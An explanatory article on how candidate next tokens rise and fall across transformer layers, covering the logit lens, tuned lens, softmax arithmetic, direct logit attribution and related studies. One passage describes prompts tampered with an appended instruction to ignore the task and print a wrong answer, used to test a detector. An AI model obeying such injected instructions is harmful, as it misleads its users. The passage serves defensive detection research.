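# How candidate next words compete across the layers of a language model, and whether this is weighing options

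## How a language model scores its next word

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To produce a sentence, a program runs the network on the text so far, picks one piece according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the text passes through a stack of similarly built layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

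Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow, can inspect the computation between any two layers. They often find that several words seem to compete, with different words scoring highest at different layers. Strictly speaking, this counts as weighing options only if the model represents at least two options, assesses each of them, and selects one by comparing the assessments. Much simpler processes can make words rise and fall, and some of these changes come only from the arithmetic that turns scores into probabilities.

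### Tokens, layers and a running sum

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses small transformers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In vocabularies of this kind, a name such as "Ralph" is often a single token when a space comes before it, but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. "Next word" is therefore a loose term for the next token, which is what the model scores, and the model may output a rare word as several tokens. A candidate is a word or token that the model might output and that is favoured inside the model according to some measurement.

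The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, with some hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream at that position. Every layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. At the last token of the text, the state after the final layer $L$ is therefore a plain sum:

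$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \text{(outputs of all attention heads)} + \text{(outputs of all MLP layers)}$$

The stream does no processing of its own, so information that one component adds stays there until another cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, perhaps to free up room in a crowded vector, and perhaps only under certain conditions. In an experiment, a component that clears out old information can therefore look like one that opposes a candidate word.

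Each layer has two parts. One is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, mixes the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights, passes the mixture through a fixed matrix, and adds the result to the current position. It computes which positions to draw from separately from what it copies from them. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that when such a head puts its weight on a token, it makes that token more likely to come next.

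Because of this separation, a head that raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". The part of the head that determines its effect on the output has no access to the "in" or the "at". So a word can gain support inside a model just because it shares a head with a more suitable word.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a standard small network that works on one position at a time. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream, and the strength of its response sets how much of one fixed vector it adds to the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had made little progress in understanding them.

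After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called its logit, which measures how far the final vector points in the direction of that token's column. Researchers can also score tokens at earlier layers with the logit lens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents as the ordinary output formula with an intermediate vector in place of the final one.

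### From logits to probabilities

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0. The table shows their probabilities before and after each of two separate changes.

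| | Logits (A, B, C) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Log-odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | +0.5 |
| B raised by 1 | 2.0, 2.5, 0 | 0.359 | 0.592 | 0.049 | −0.5 |
| A lowered by 1 | 1.0, 1.5, 0 | 0.331 | 0.547 | 0.122 | −0.5 |

In both altered rows, B overtakes A, and A loses more than a third of its probability. A's logit changes only in the last row. In the middle row it stays at 2.0, and A's probability falls because B takes a larger share and the probabilities must sum to one. A falling probability therefore does not show that any part of the model suppressed the token.

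The log-odds of two tokens, the difference between their log-probabilities, equal the difference between their logits, because the denominator of the softmax cancels. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses this quantity to measure a model's confidence in one name over another. But the log-odds of A against B move from +0.5 to −0.5 in both altered rows, so they don't distinguish promoting B from suppressing A either. The probability of C does distinguish them. When B's logit rises, C and A both become less probable, and A stays about 7.4 times as probable as C. When A's logit drops, C becomes more probable, and the ratio falls to about 2.7.

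A claim that token A's logit fell needs a reference point, because adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Lowering A's logit by 1 therefore has the same effect on the probabilities as raising every other token's logit by 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend centring the logits on zero, which at least makes the average logit the baseline.

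Probabilities also distort the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. By the formula above, a token at 0.2 percent rises to about 1.5 percent, while one at 14 percent rises to about 55. A probability already near zero also has little room to fall, which can hide an effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes an experiment in which the right answer started from an average probability of only 0.03. Measuring probability missed a head that earlier work had shown to push against the right answer, although the logit difference revealed it. Both teams prefer the logit difference for this sort of work, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an intervention that merely damages the model flattens all its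 preferences. If the wrong answer was ahead, this flattening will look like progress by the right one, so they suggest checking the individual logits too.

A program outside the network then uses the probabilities to choose a token. It may always take the most probable one, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random drawing, B in the starting row would appear about one time in three, even though nothing in the network ranked it above A.

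### Tools for looking inside

Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit splits into one contribution per component. Researchers call this split direct logit attribution. Suppose that A's logit of 2.0 consists of 0.3 from the original token vector, 2.2 from an attention head and −0.5 from an MLP layer, and that the same three sources give B 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. The MLP layer then shifts the log-odds by 1.0 towards B, half of it by lowering A and half by raising B. The final probabilities don't show this breakdown. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula, in which a component's contribution to a token's logit is its output vector times that token's unembedding column. The split is exact only if the rescaling before the readout is treated as a constant. It also measures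 only direct effects, so a head that affects the logits by feeding a later layer can score zero.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes. Certain attention heads lower the logits of digits already present in their part of the grid and raise those of absent digits. The paper then tests this interpretation by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero or, as here, with its average. Ablating one head changed the target logits by 1.43 and the control logits by −0.17, which is good evidence that the head lowers the target logits. Ablation can understate a component's effect, because in some models backup heads become active when another head is ablated and replace part of its effect.

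A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a model's internal states. High accuracy means that the states carry information about the property, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that the model may not use it.

Activation patching is more targeted than ablation. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an internal state, and then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the corresponding state with the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises relative to "Rome", the saved state carried something about the landmark, since little else differs between the two prompts. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If two components can each produce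 the right answer alone, restoring either is enough, but overwriting only one leaves the answer unchanged.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal state, or subtracting it, and observing the output. For example, subtracting enough of a direction for positive sentiment can make the model write negative text.

A feature is a direction that is active on relatively few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name. Models appear to encode more features than their vectors have dimensions, so single neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary model, commonly a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ferrando and colleagues cite measurements in which this sum missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the original states.

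### Four questions

Researchers can use a probe to test whether a candidate is represented inside the model. If the probe can predict from a middle layer's state that "The Colosseum is in" will continue with "Rome" and not "Paris", then that state carries information that favours "Rome", whatever later layers do with it.

Whether a probe finds "Rome" at layer 20 does not settle whether the model uses that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criterion for representation, which requires the information in a pattern of activity to help the system perform its task. Plenty of readable information fails this test. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models of balanced brackets, in which probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested. Removing the directions that the probes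 relied on had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that patching some middle-layer states in image models that count objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those states.

In the table, B's gain reduced A's probability by more than a third, although only the softmax linked them. If candidates also affected one another inside the network, strengthening the support for "Rome" at an early layer would cause some later component to lower the logit of "Paris". This is called mutual inhibition, and the only way to establish it is to change one candidate's support and measure the effect on the other's logit.

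Two networks could give identical probabilities on a prompt even if only one of them assesses the candidates and compares them. In the first network, one head adds 2.0 to the score for "Rome" and another adds 1.5 to the score for "Paris". Neither head has access to the other's result, and "Rome" comes out ahead because its number is larger. The second network computes how well each city fits the sentence, brings the two results together in one place, and uses the difference between them to determine the output.

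## Reading a prediction at every layer: the logit lens of 2020 and the tuned lens of 2023

To tell those two networks apart, a researcher first needs to see the scores before the last layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found a way to do this with little computation and described it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. It normally applies the unembedding only to the final state. nostalgebraist also applied it to the earlier states, and most of them gave readable guesses at the next word.

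### GPT-2, layer by layer

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream after $\ell$ layers, and $F_j(x^{j})$ the update that the next layer adds to $x^{j}$. For any layer $\ell$, the model's final logits are

$$\text{Norm}\Big[x^{\ell} + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L-1} F_j(x^{j})\Big]\, W_U$$

where Norm is the final rescaling and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The logit lens drops the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{Norm}[x^{\ell}]\, W_U$$

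A reading after layer 20 is therefore the output GPT-2 would give if layers 21 to 48 added nothing. Computing it takes one matrix multiplication and no training.

The post's main example is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The table gives some of the top-ranked tokens that nostalgebraist found at earlier layers.

| Text so far | Top token at an earlier layer | Token that came next in the abstract |
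|---|---|---|
| "We train GPT-3" | "000" | "," |
| "GPT-3, an" | "enormous", "massive" | "aut" |
| "an aut" | "oreceptor" | "oregressive" |
| "model with 175" | "million" | "billion" |

In the third row, the top token later changed to the correct "oregressive". In the fourth row, it changed from "million" to a comma, and this final answer was also wrong.

In these examples, nostalgebraist saw a rough sequence. The earliest layers often give nonsense, later layers give shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register), and still later ones give better guesses, though some passages skip a stage. The post also tracks the rank of the model's final top guess at every layer. In most cases, the uncertainty had shrunk drastically by the middle of the network, even where the top few candidates were still in the wrong order, and the later layers mainly refined the guess.

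The post's other claim needed correcting. It compares layers by their KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution $q$ stands in for another distribution $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. By this measure, the state after the first layer looked more like the output than like the input token, and nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 discards its input immediately. Commenters objected that KL divergence isn't a distance and suggested measuring from the input instead. This made the jump after the first layer much smaller but didn't eliminate it, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is near the top of a vocabulary of 50,257.

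In one example, the text said that people sometimes mean a state of matter when they say "plasma". It then began a sentence about other times, which stopped after "when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word. The logit lens ranked "plasma" low at that position until the very last layers, although the model must have been carrying the word somewhere in order to copy it. So a word's low rank doesn't show that the model lacks the information. nostalgebraist called the method a lens because it extracts only some of the information in the activations.

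Why does it work at all? The post gives two reasons. Each layer adds its update to the existing vector, so the directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next unless something pushes them to change. And training usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Changing a quantity by 1 in a single layer costs $1^2 = 1$, for example, while changing it by a quarter in each of four layers costs $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$. (The idea wasn't entirely new. A reader pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier model that fills in missing words, had used essentially the same technique a few months before.)

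### Where the logit lens breaks down

Neither reason guarantees that the logit lens will work. The post notes that a modified GPT-2 could rotate all its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation before using them. Its outputs would be identical to the original's, but the logit lens would return gibberish.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023; last revised November 2025) shows that real models can come close to this. The models it tested date from 2019 to 2023 and are small by current standards, so the details are dated, but the faults are general. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in a variant that still runs the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, the one the model had just read. Taken at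 face value, those readings would suggest that the model was about to repeat that token.

The paper names several causes. Layers may add updates whose average is far from zero, and later layers may rely on that average, so deleting the updates gives the readout a kind of vector it doesn't normally receive. A few dimensions of the residual stream also have very high variance and appear only after a certain depth. In Pythia 12B, one of a family of open models built for research, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and outweigh all the others. Even with those two removed, the statistical pattern of the states drifts steadily with depth and often changes sharply at the final layer, the only layer whose format the unembedding fits.

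The logit lens also has a subtler fault that bears directly on competition between candidates. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability the lens gave each token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's real output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages, which they call the bias of the lens. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The lens's probability for a typical token, weighted by how often the model predicts it, was therefore too low by a factor of about 16 to 32, while other tokens got too much. By the same measure, the final output of Pythia 160M differs from that of the far larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

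With a bias like that, the layers' readings can't be a belief that responds to evidence, because a rational forecaster's estimates shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If the lens always underrates commas at layer 10, we can expect their probability to rise between that layer and the output. A rise on a particular prompt may therefore have nothing to do with that prompt.

### The tuned lens

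Belrose and colleagues' repair keeps the unembedding and changes what goes into it. In place of the deleted updates they add a constant vector $b_{\ell}$, learned separately for each layer, which can stand in for what the remaining layers contribute on average. They also multiply the state by a learned square matrix $A_{\ell}$, which can turn the directions used at layer $\ell$ into those that the final layer uses:

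$$\text{TunedLens}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

Each layer's matrix and constant form an affine map, which the paper calls a translator. At GPT-2's width, the matrix would have 1,600 × 1,600 entries, about 2.6 million, whereas training a new unembedding for each layer would require 80 million per layer.

Training leaves the language model itself untouched. The researchers run it on text, record the states and the final output distribution $p$, and adjust each translator so that the distribution $q_{\ell}$ from the lens comes as close as possible to $p$:

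$$\min_{A_{\ell},\, b_{\ell}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[ D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_{\ell}) \big]$$

Each translator starts as the identity, so it initially gives the same predictions as the logit lens. It is then trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each to match the model's own output rather than the next word in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't push a translator to learn facts about language that the model itself hasn't learned.

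They then evaluated both lenses on 16.4 million tokens of other text. Perplexity is lower when a predictor gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model they tried. It also produced readable guesses for GPT-Neo in layers where the logit lens produced none.

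Its bias was also much lower, but this matters less than it seems to. A lens that ignored its input and returned the same average distribution for every text would have zero bias, and its failure would show only in its perplexity.

The researchers also tested whether neighbouring layers share a format by applying the translator trained on one layer to another and measuring how much worse it predicted. In Pythia 12B, this transfer penalty was low between nearby layers and grew as the layers' statistical patterns diverged, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the penalty and the similarity of the patterns. Translators trained on layers with the two outlier dimensions did worse on layers without them than the other way round. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA 13B further, with predictions at most 0.3 bits per byte worse.

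Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the lens finds, which the earlier results don't show. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions that, when ablated by replacing their values with the average, changed the tuned lens's output most. They then ablated the same directions in the running model and measured the change in its actual output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens's output but a small effect on the model's.

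In a second intervention, on Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with those from another, randomly chosen text, and checked whether the lens's distribution and the model's output shifted the same way. Agreement increased with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

These are good tests of whether the lens relies on parts of the state that matter to the model, but they are weaker evidence about any particular word in a reading. The lens and the model can both use a direction that the lens reads as "red", even if the model would only compute "red" from it in later layers.

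The sequence of readings carries usable information. The paper defines a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top guess stops changing. On eleven multiple-choice tasks, examples that took Pythia 12B more training steps to learn tended to have a greater prediction depth. The correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.66, and the tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of the eleven tasks, compared with the logit lens. In another experiment, the researchers appended an instruction to ignore the task and print a wrong answer. An outlier detector that used only the layer-by-layer probabilities of the answer options picked out the tampered prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector that used the raw state at a single middle layer did about as well overall, so detecting the tampering didn't require tracking predictions across layers.

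### One prediction, refined at every layer

Belrose and colleagues interpret this as iterative inference, a view that Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed in 2017 for image classifiers. In its strongest form, the view holds that the residual stream encodes a full prediction of the next token at every layer, and that each layer's update slightly improves this prediction.

The argument for it is short. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the prediction error that results from applying the readout directly to a state $x$. If the updates are small, the error at the end is approximately

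$$\mathcal{L}(x^{L}) \approx \mathcal{L}(x^{\ell}) + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L-1} \Big\langle F_j(x^{j}),\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x^{j})}{\partial x^{j}} \Big\rangle$$

Each term in the sum is negative when the layer's update points in a direction that lowers the error. Training reduces the left-hand side, so it pushes every layer towards updates that improve the prediction at that layer.

Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95 percent of the time. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, but random vectors with as many dimensions would rarely exceed 0.0006. They also deleted the model's 32 layers one at a time. Deleting the first layer greatly increased the error, but deleting any other barely raised it, as one would expect if neighbouring layers make similar small corrections to a shared prediction.

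This is strong evidence that updates tend to improve the current guess, but rather weak evidence that they do nothing else. At a cosine of 0.05, the part of the update along the gradient accounts for 0.25 percent of the update's squared length. The rest could be information used by later layers or in predicting later words. Compensation of the kind that backup heads provide could also explain the deletion result.

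Later layers do not always improve the prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested several recent open models on sequences from an artificial random process whose correct next-symbol probabilities the researchers could calculate. The tuned lens readings were closest to those probabilities at early to middle layers, and later layers moved the output slightly away from them. The paper's tentative explanation is that patterns learned from ordinary text take over. Lens studies of ordinary tasks have also found cases where middle layers favour a correct answer but the final layer does not.

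The smooth approach to the final answer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the tuned lens trains every layer's translator to predict that answer. If later states simply contain more of what determines the final answer, their readings will get steadily closer to it, whatever the layers in between are doing.

Iterative inference doesn't require a network to weigh candidates against each other. The softmax puts all candidates in one probability distribution, so "Paris" can become less likely just because the score for "Rome" rises. A network that compares the two cities and one that merely adds up their scores could therefore produce the same smooth sequence of readings. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applies the idea of iterative inference and both lenses to recurrent language models, which process text one token at a time through a running memory.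 The idea therefore fits a broad class of networks that add updates to a running vector, but it explains little about how any of them chooses a word.

### When a second-placed token means something

Applying the unembedding and a softmax to any vector, even a random one, ranks the entire vocabulary, so some word always comes second. Finding "Paris" in second place behind "Rome" at layer 20 is therefore not by itself evidence that the model represents Paris as an alternative.

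A token can look like a plausible runner-up simply because its unembedding column is similar to the leading token's. GPT-2 has 50,257 of these columns in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and a state that points towards one column also points partly towards others. If "Paris" and "Rome" have similar columns, an update that raises the score of "Rome" will also raise the score of "Paris". Systematic bias can also make common words look like runners-up.

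A useful first control is a matched prompt on which the runner-up should not appear. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with their Jacobian lens, which replaces the tuned lens's trained matrix with the average measured effect of a small change in the state on the model's present and later outputs. The Anthropic team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" across a range of layers. In a larger set of such trials, the target concept almost never ranked first without the instruction, so neither the sentence nor the lens was supplying it.

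The same example raises another difficulty, because "orange" was never a candidate for the next token, which was "edly". Gurnee and colleagues also found words like this in ordinary reasoning. On one prompt, the model had to identify the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". The table shows the top tokens for that prompt under three lenses, with depth as a percentage of the network.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
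|---|---|---|---|
| About 38 to 58 | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
| Above 58 | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Last few layers | "red" | "red" | "red" |

In the logit lens column, "Mars" ranks first until "red" overtakes it. The same pattern could appear whether "Mars" is a rival answer or a step in the reasoning that leads to "red". To test intermediate concepts like this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for one concept with the direction for another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. It often did. Swapping "Mars" for another planet would change the colour in the output if "Mars" is a reasoning step, but would produce the other planet's name if it is a rival answer. The swap therefore distinguishes the two cases better than the logit lens reading alone. To test a suspected runner-up, one could remove its direction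 and check whether its final probability falls more than it does when the direction of a lower-ranked token is removed.

The tuned lens column shows the danger of using a trained map. It gives "red" from a depth of 38 percent onwards and never puts "Mars" on top. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the map picks up early signs of what kind of word is coming and fills in the most likely word of that kind. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the tuned lens recovered fewer of those steps than either of the other lenses. These tests measure what the Anthropic team's lens is meant to do, which is find intermediate concepts. The tuned lens is meant to predict the output, and it did that best at every depth. Still, the results show that a lens can match the output early without showing what a layer has computed.

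Training a lens on the model's own output only partly solves this problem. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* trained one lens on the correct probabilities of its artificial process and another on the model's output, and argues that only the second is safe from learning more than the model has computed. That is true for the model as a whole, but a translator at layer 10 can still learn a regularity that the model applies only at layer 25. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) has a possible example. In a model that continues "best of times" with "worst", the logit lens shows the relevant components only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows one promoting "worst" at layer 3. The paper takes this to mean that the tuned lens recovered information that was already there in rotated form. The readings alone can't rule out that the translator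 added part of the prediction, and removing that component from the running model would be a better test.

In the earliest layers the constant $b_{\ell}$ is the main suspect. When a state says nothing about the next token, the translator with the lowest KL divergence returns the model's average output whatever the text, and the top token is then simply a common one. Gurnee and colleagues took the constant away and found that, through the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens became almost identical to the logit lens, which is noise at those depths. They conclude that its advantage there came from the constant alone and owed nothing to the input. (The standard recipe starts each matrix at the identity and penalises departures from it, so a matrix that barely moved may also reflect how little there was to gain.)

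Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, reached a different conclusion about older models. Their early tuned lens readings were mostly very frequent tokens. To test whether the lens caused this, they retrained it so that the most frequent token counted for a thousandth as much, and that token still dominated the early layers. They infer that the readings reflect what the early states contain. The retraining rules out an excess of common words in the lens's training as the cause, but it doesn't show that "the" is a candidate at a given layer, because a state with no information about the next word would give the same reading. Removing the constant and comparing with the logit lens, which has no trained parts, are more direct checks. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, reports that the two lenses show broadly the same timing in GPT-2 Small, with small gains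 in accuracy at first, then gains of 5 to 6 percentage points per layer at layers 7 to 9.

The tuned lens's extra training doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the tuned lens to positions that hold pieces of an image, where the next word is a poor guide to the content. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one combination of language model and image encoder, and did worse in the other three.

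*PatchLens* (2026) notes that a lens reading shows information present at a layer, but the model may rely on information that never reaches the top of the ranking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also classifies the tuned lens as correlational. Addressing this limit requires a test that doesn't involve the lens, and Gupta and colleagues ran one on Pythia 6.9B. They took the state from a prompt that asks whether a text is "positive" or "negative" and patched it into the same layer of a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with a letter. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. That depth closely matched the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options in the top places, so in this case the lens had found a real change in the computation. The match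 concerns which set of answers the model will draw from and doesn't establish whether later layers compare the answers in that set.

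## How the ranking of candidates changes through the layers, from 2022

A lens can show that "Rome" overtook "Paris" between two layers, but not whether something raised "Rome" or lowered "Paris". Finding out requires examining what the layers in between added to the residual stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) did this for the MLP layers of two models in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They concluded that these layers work mostly by raising candidates, and that a leading word usually loses its place because others rise past it.

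### How an MLP layer raises a candidate

An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' fixed vectors, each scaled by that neuron's response. If $x$ is the incoming state, $k_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ responds to, and $f$ is a function that cuts negative values to about zero, then

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Direct logit attribution also works for single neurons. If we ignore the final rescaling, neuron $i$ adds $m_i\,(v_i \cdot e_w)$ to the logit of token $w$, where $e_w$ is that token's column in the unembedding.

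Training fixes the score $v_i \cdot e_w$, so each vector ranks the whole vocabulary in the same order whatever the text. The prompt only determines the response, which multiplies the vector's scores. One vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its highest-scoring tokens. Suppose it scores "tea" at 0.5 and "coffee" at 0.6. A response of 2 then adds 1.0 to the logit of "tea" and 1.2 to that of "coffee", even if nothing in the prompt favours coffee.

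To check whether such lists are meaningful, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of vectors randomly sampled from each model. In WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, the students assigned 55 percent of the tokens to a pattern, compared with 23 percent for randomly generated vectors. In a 12-layer GPT-2, the figures were 37 and 16 percent. The students found an average of 1.5 patterns per list in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2.

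The researchers then ran 2,000 passages through WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2 and identified two kinds of update. In a saturation event, an MLP layer moves the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stays. In an elimination event, an MLP layer pushes the leading token down the ranking, and the researchers used the largest such drop in each passage. For each event, they recorded the promoted or demoted token's score from each of the ten strongest vectors in the layer. The table shows the highest, mean and lowest of those ten scores, averaged over all events.

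| Model | Event | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Token settles in first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Token settles in first place | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Token loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

The high scores in the first row partly result from the selection, because a token that takes the lead must have gained on its rivals. The second row is stronger evidence. If MLP layers worked by pushing candidates down, selecting the updates in which a token fell should have produced clearly negative scores, but the mean was close to zero. This matches the earlier example, in which B overtakes A while A's logit stays at 2.0. The evidence from WikiLM is weaker, since the rising tokens there also had a mean near zero and the argument relies on their highest scores.

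The mean could also be near zero because some of the roughly 2,000 displaced tokens in GPT-2 lost support while others gained some, but less than their rivals did. The last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM are an exception, because some of the strongest vectors there sharply lowered the leading token. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to small groups of vectors that promote either very rare or very common tokens. These vectors were active mostly when the text was at most three tokens long or when the next token was obvious.

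An intervention supports the idea that promotion alone can change what a model writes. The researchers chose ten vectors whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their strength at a high value while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, though the model became somewhat less accurate in general, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3. Banning a list of offensive words reduced the share only to 46.9 percent.

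This resembles the simpler of the two networks described earlier, in which separate components add to the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" and the larger total wins. But the strength $m_i$ depends on the incoming state, which already contains the earlier layers' support for each candidate. A neuron could therefore respond to one candidate's lead by changing another candidate's score. Geva and colleagues measured what the vectors add but not what makes the neurons respond, so their results don't rule this out.

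### When the runners-up settle

The top token often settles well before the last layer. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, asked what the remaining layers do. They used the logit lens to rank tokens at each layer, then found the layer after which the token in each place no longer changes. In their illustration, "toy" settles in first place, "ball" in second one layer later, and "ribbon" in third one layer after that.

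They ran GPT2-XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, on 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles. On average, first place settled first, then second place, and so on down to fifth. To measure how consistent this was, they took every pair of places at a position and counted the pair as concordant if the higher place settled first. Pairs that settled at the same layer counted as discordant. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, the coefficient is

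$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The score is 1 if all the places settle in order and −1 if no pair of them does. The researchers also tested an image classifier (ViT-L/16), a speech recogniser (Whisper-large) and a copy of GPT2-XL with random weights.

| Model | Average τ | Cases with τ above zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.187 | 67% |
| GPT2-XL, untrained | 0.082 | 49% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.149 | 59% |
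| Whisper-large | 0.210 | 64% |

As a control, the researchers shuffled the settling layers within each case 1,000 times, and for GPT2-XL no shuffle gave an average as high as the real one. So the tendency is real but modest, since a coefficient of 0.187 means that about 59 percent of the pairs were in order.

Part of this result may come from how the researchers chose cases. They kept only positions where first place had settled by 85 percent of the model's depth, to leave enough layers for analysis. They set no such limit on the other places, and shuffling doesn't correct for that.

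Lioubashevski and colleagues take the untrained model's result to show that the order in which the places settle is inherent in the transformer design. The result also suggests another explanation, which needs no mechanism for ranking candidates. When a large number of scores come from a bell curve, the gap between the highest and the second highest is on average about twice the gap between the second and the third, and the gaps keep shrinking further down. Small late updates will therefore keep reordering the lower places after they have stopped affecting the top one.

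Lioubashevski and colleagues still propose such a mechanism, in which the model works on one place at a time and a switch in its internal state marks the move to the next. A simple classifier predicted from GPT2-XL's internal state which place would settle next with 91 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for chance. But it also reached 86 percent in the untrained model, where chance was 33 percent, so it may be detecting anything that tends to accompany settled ranks.

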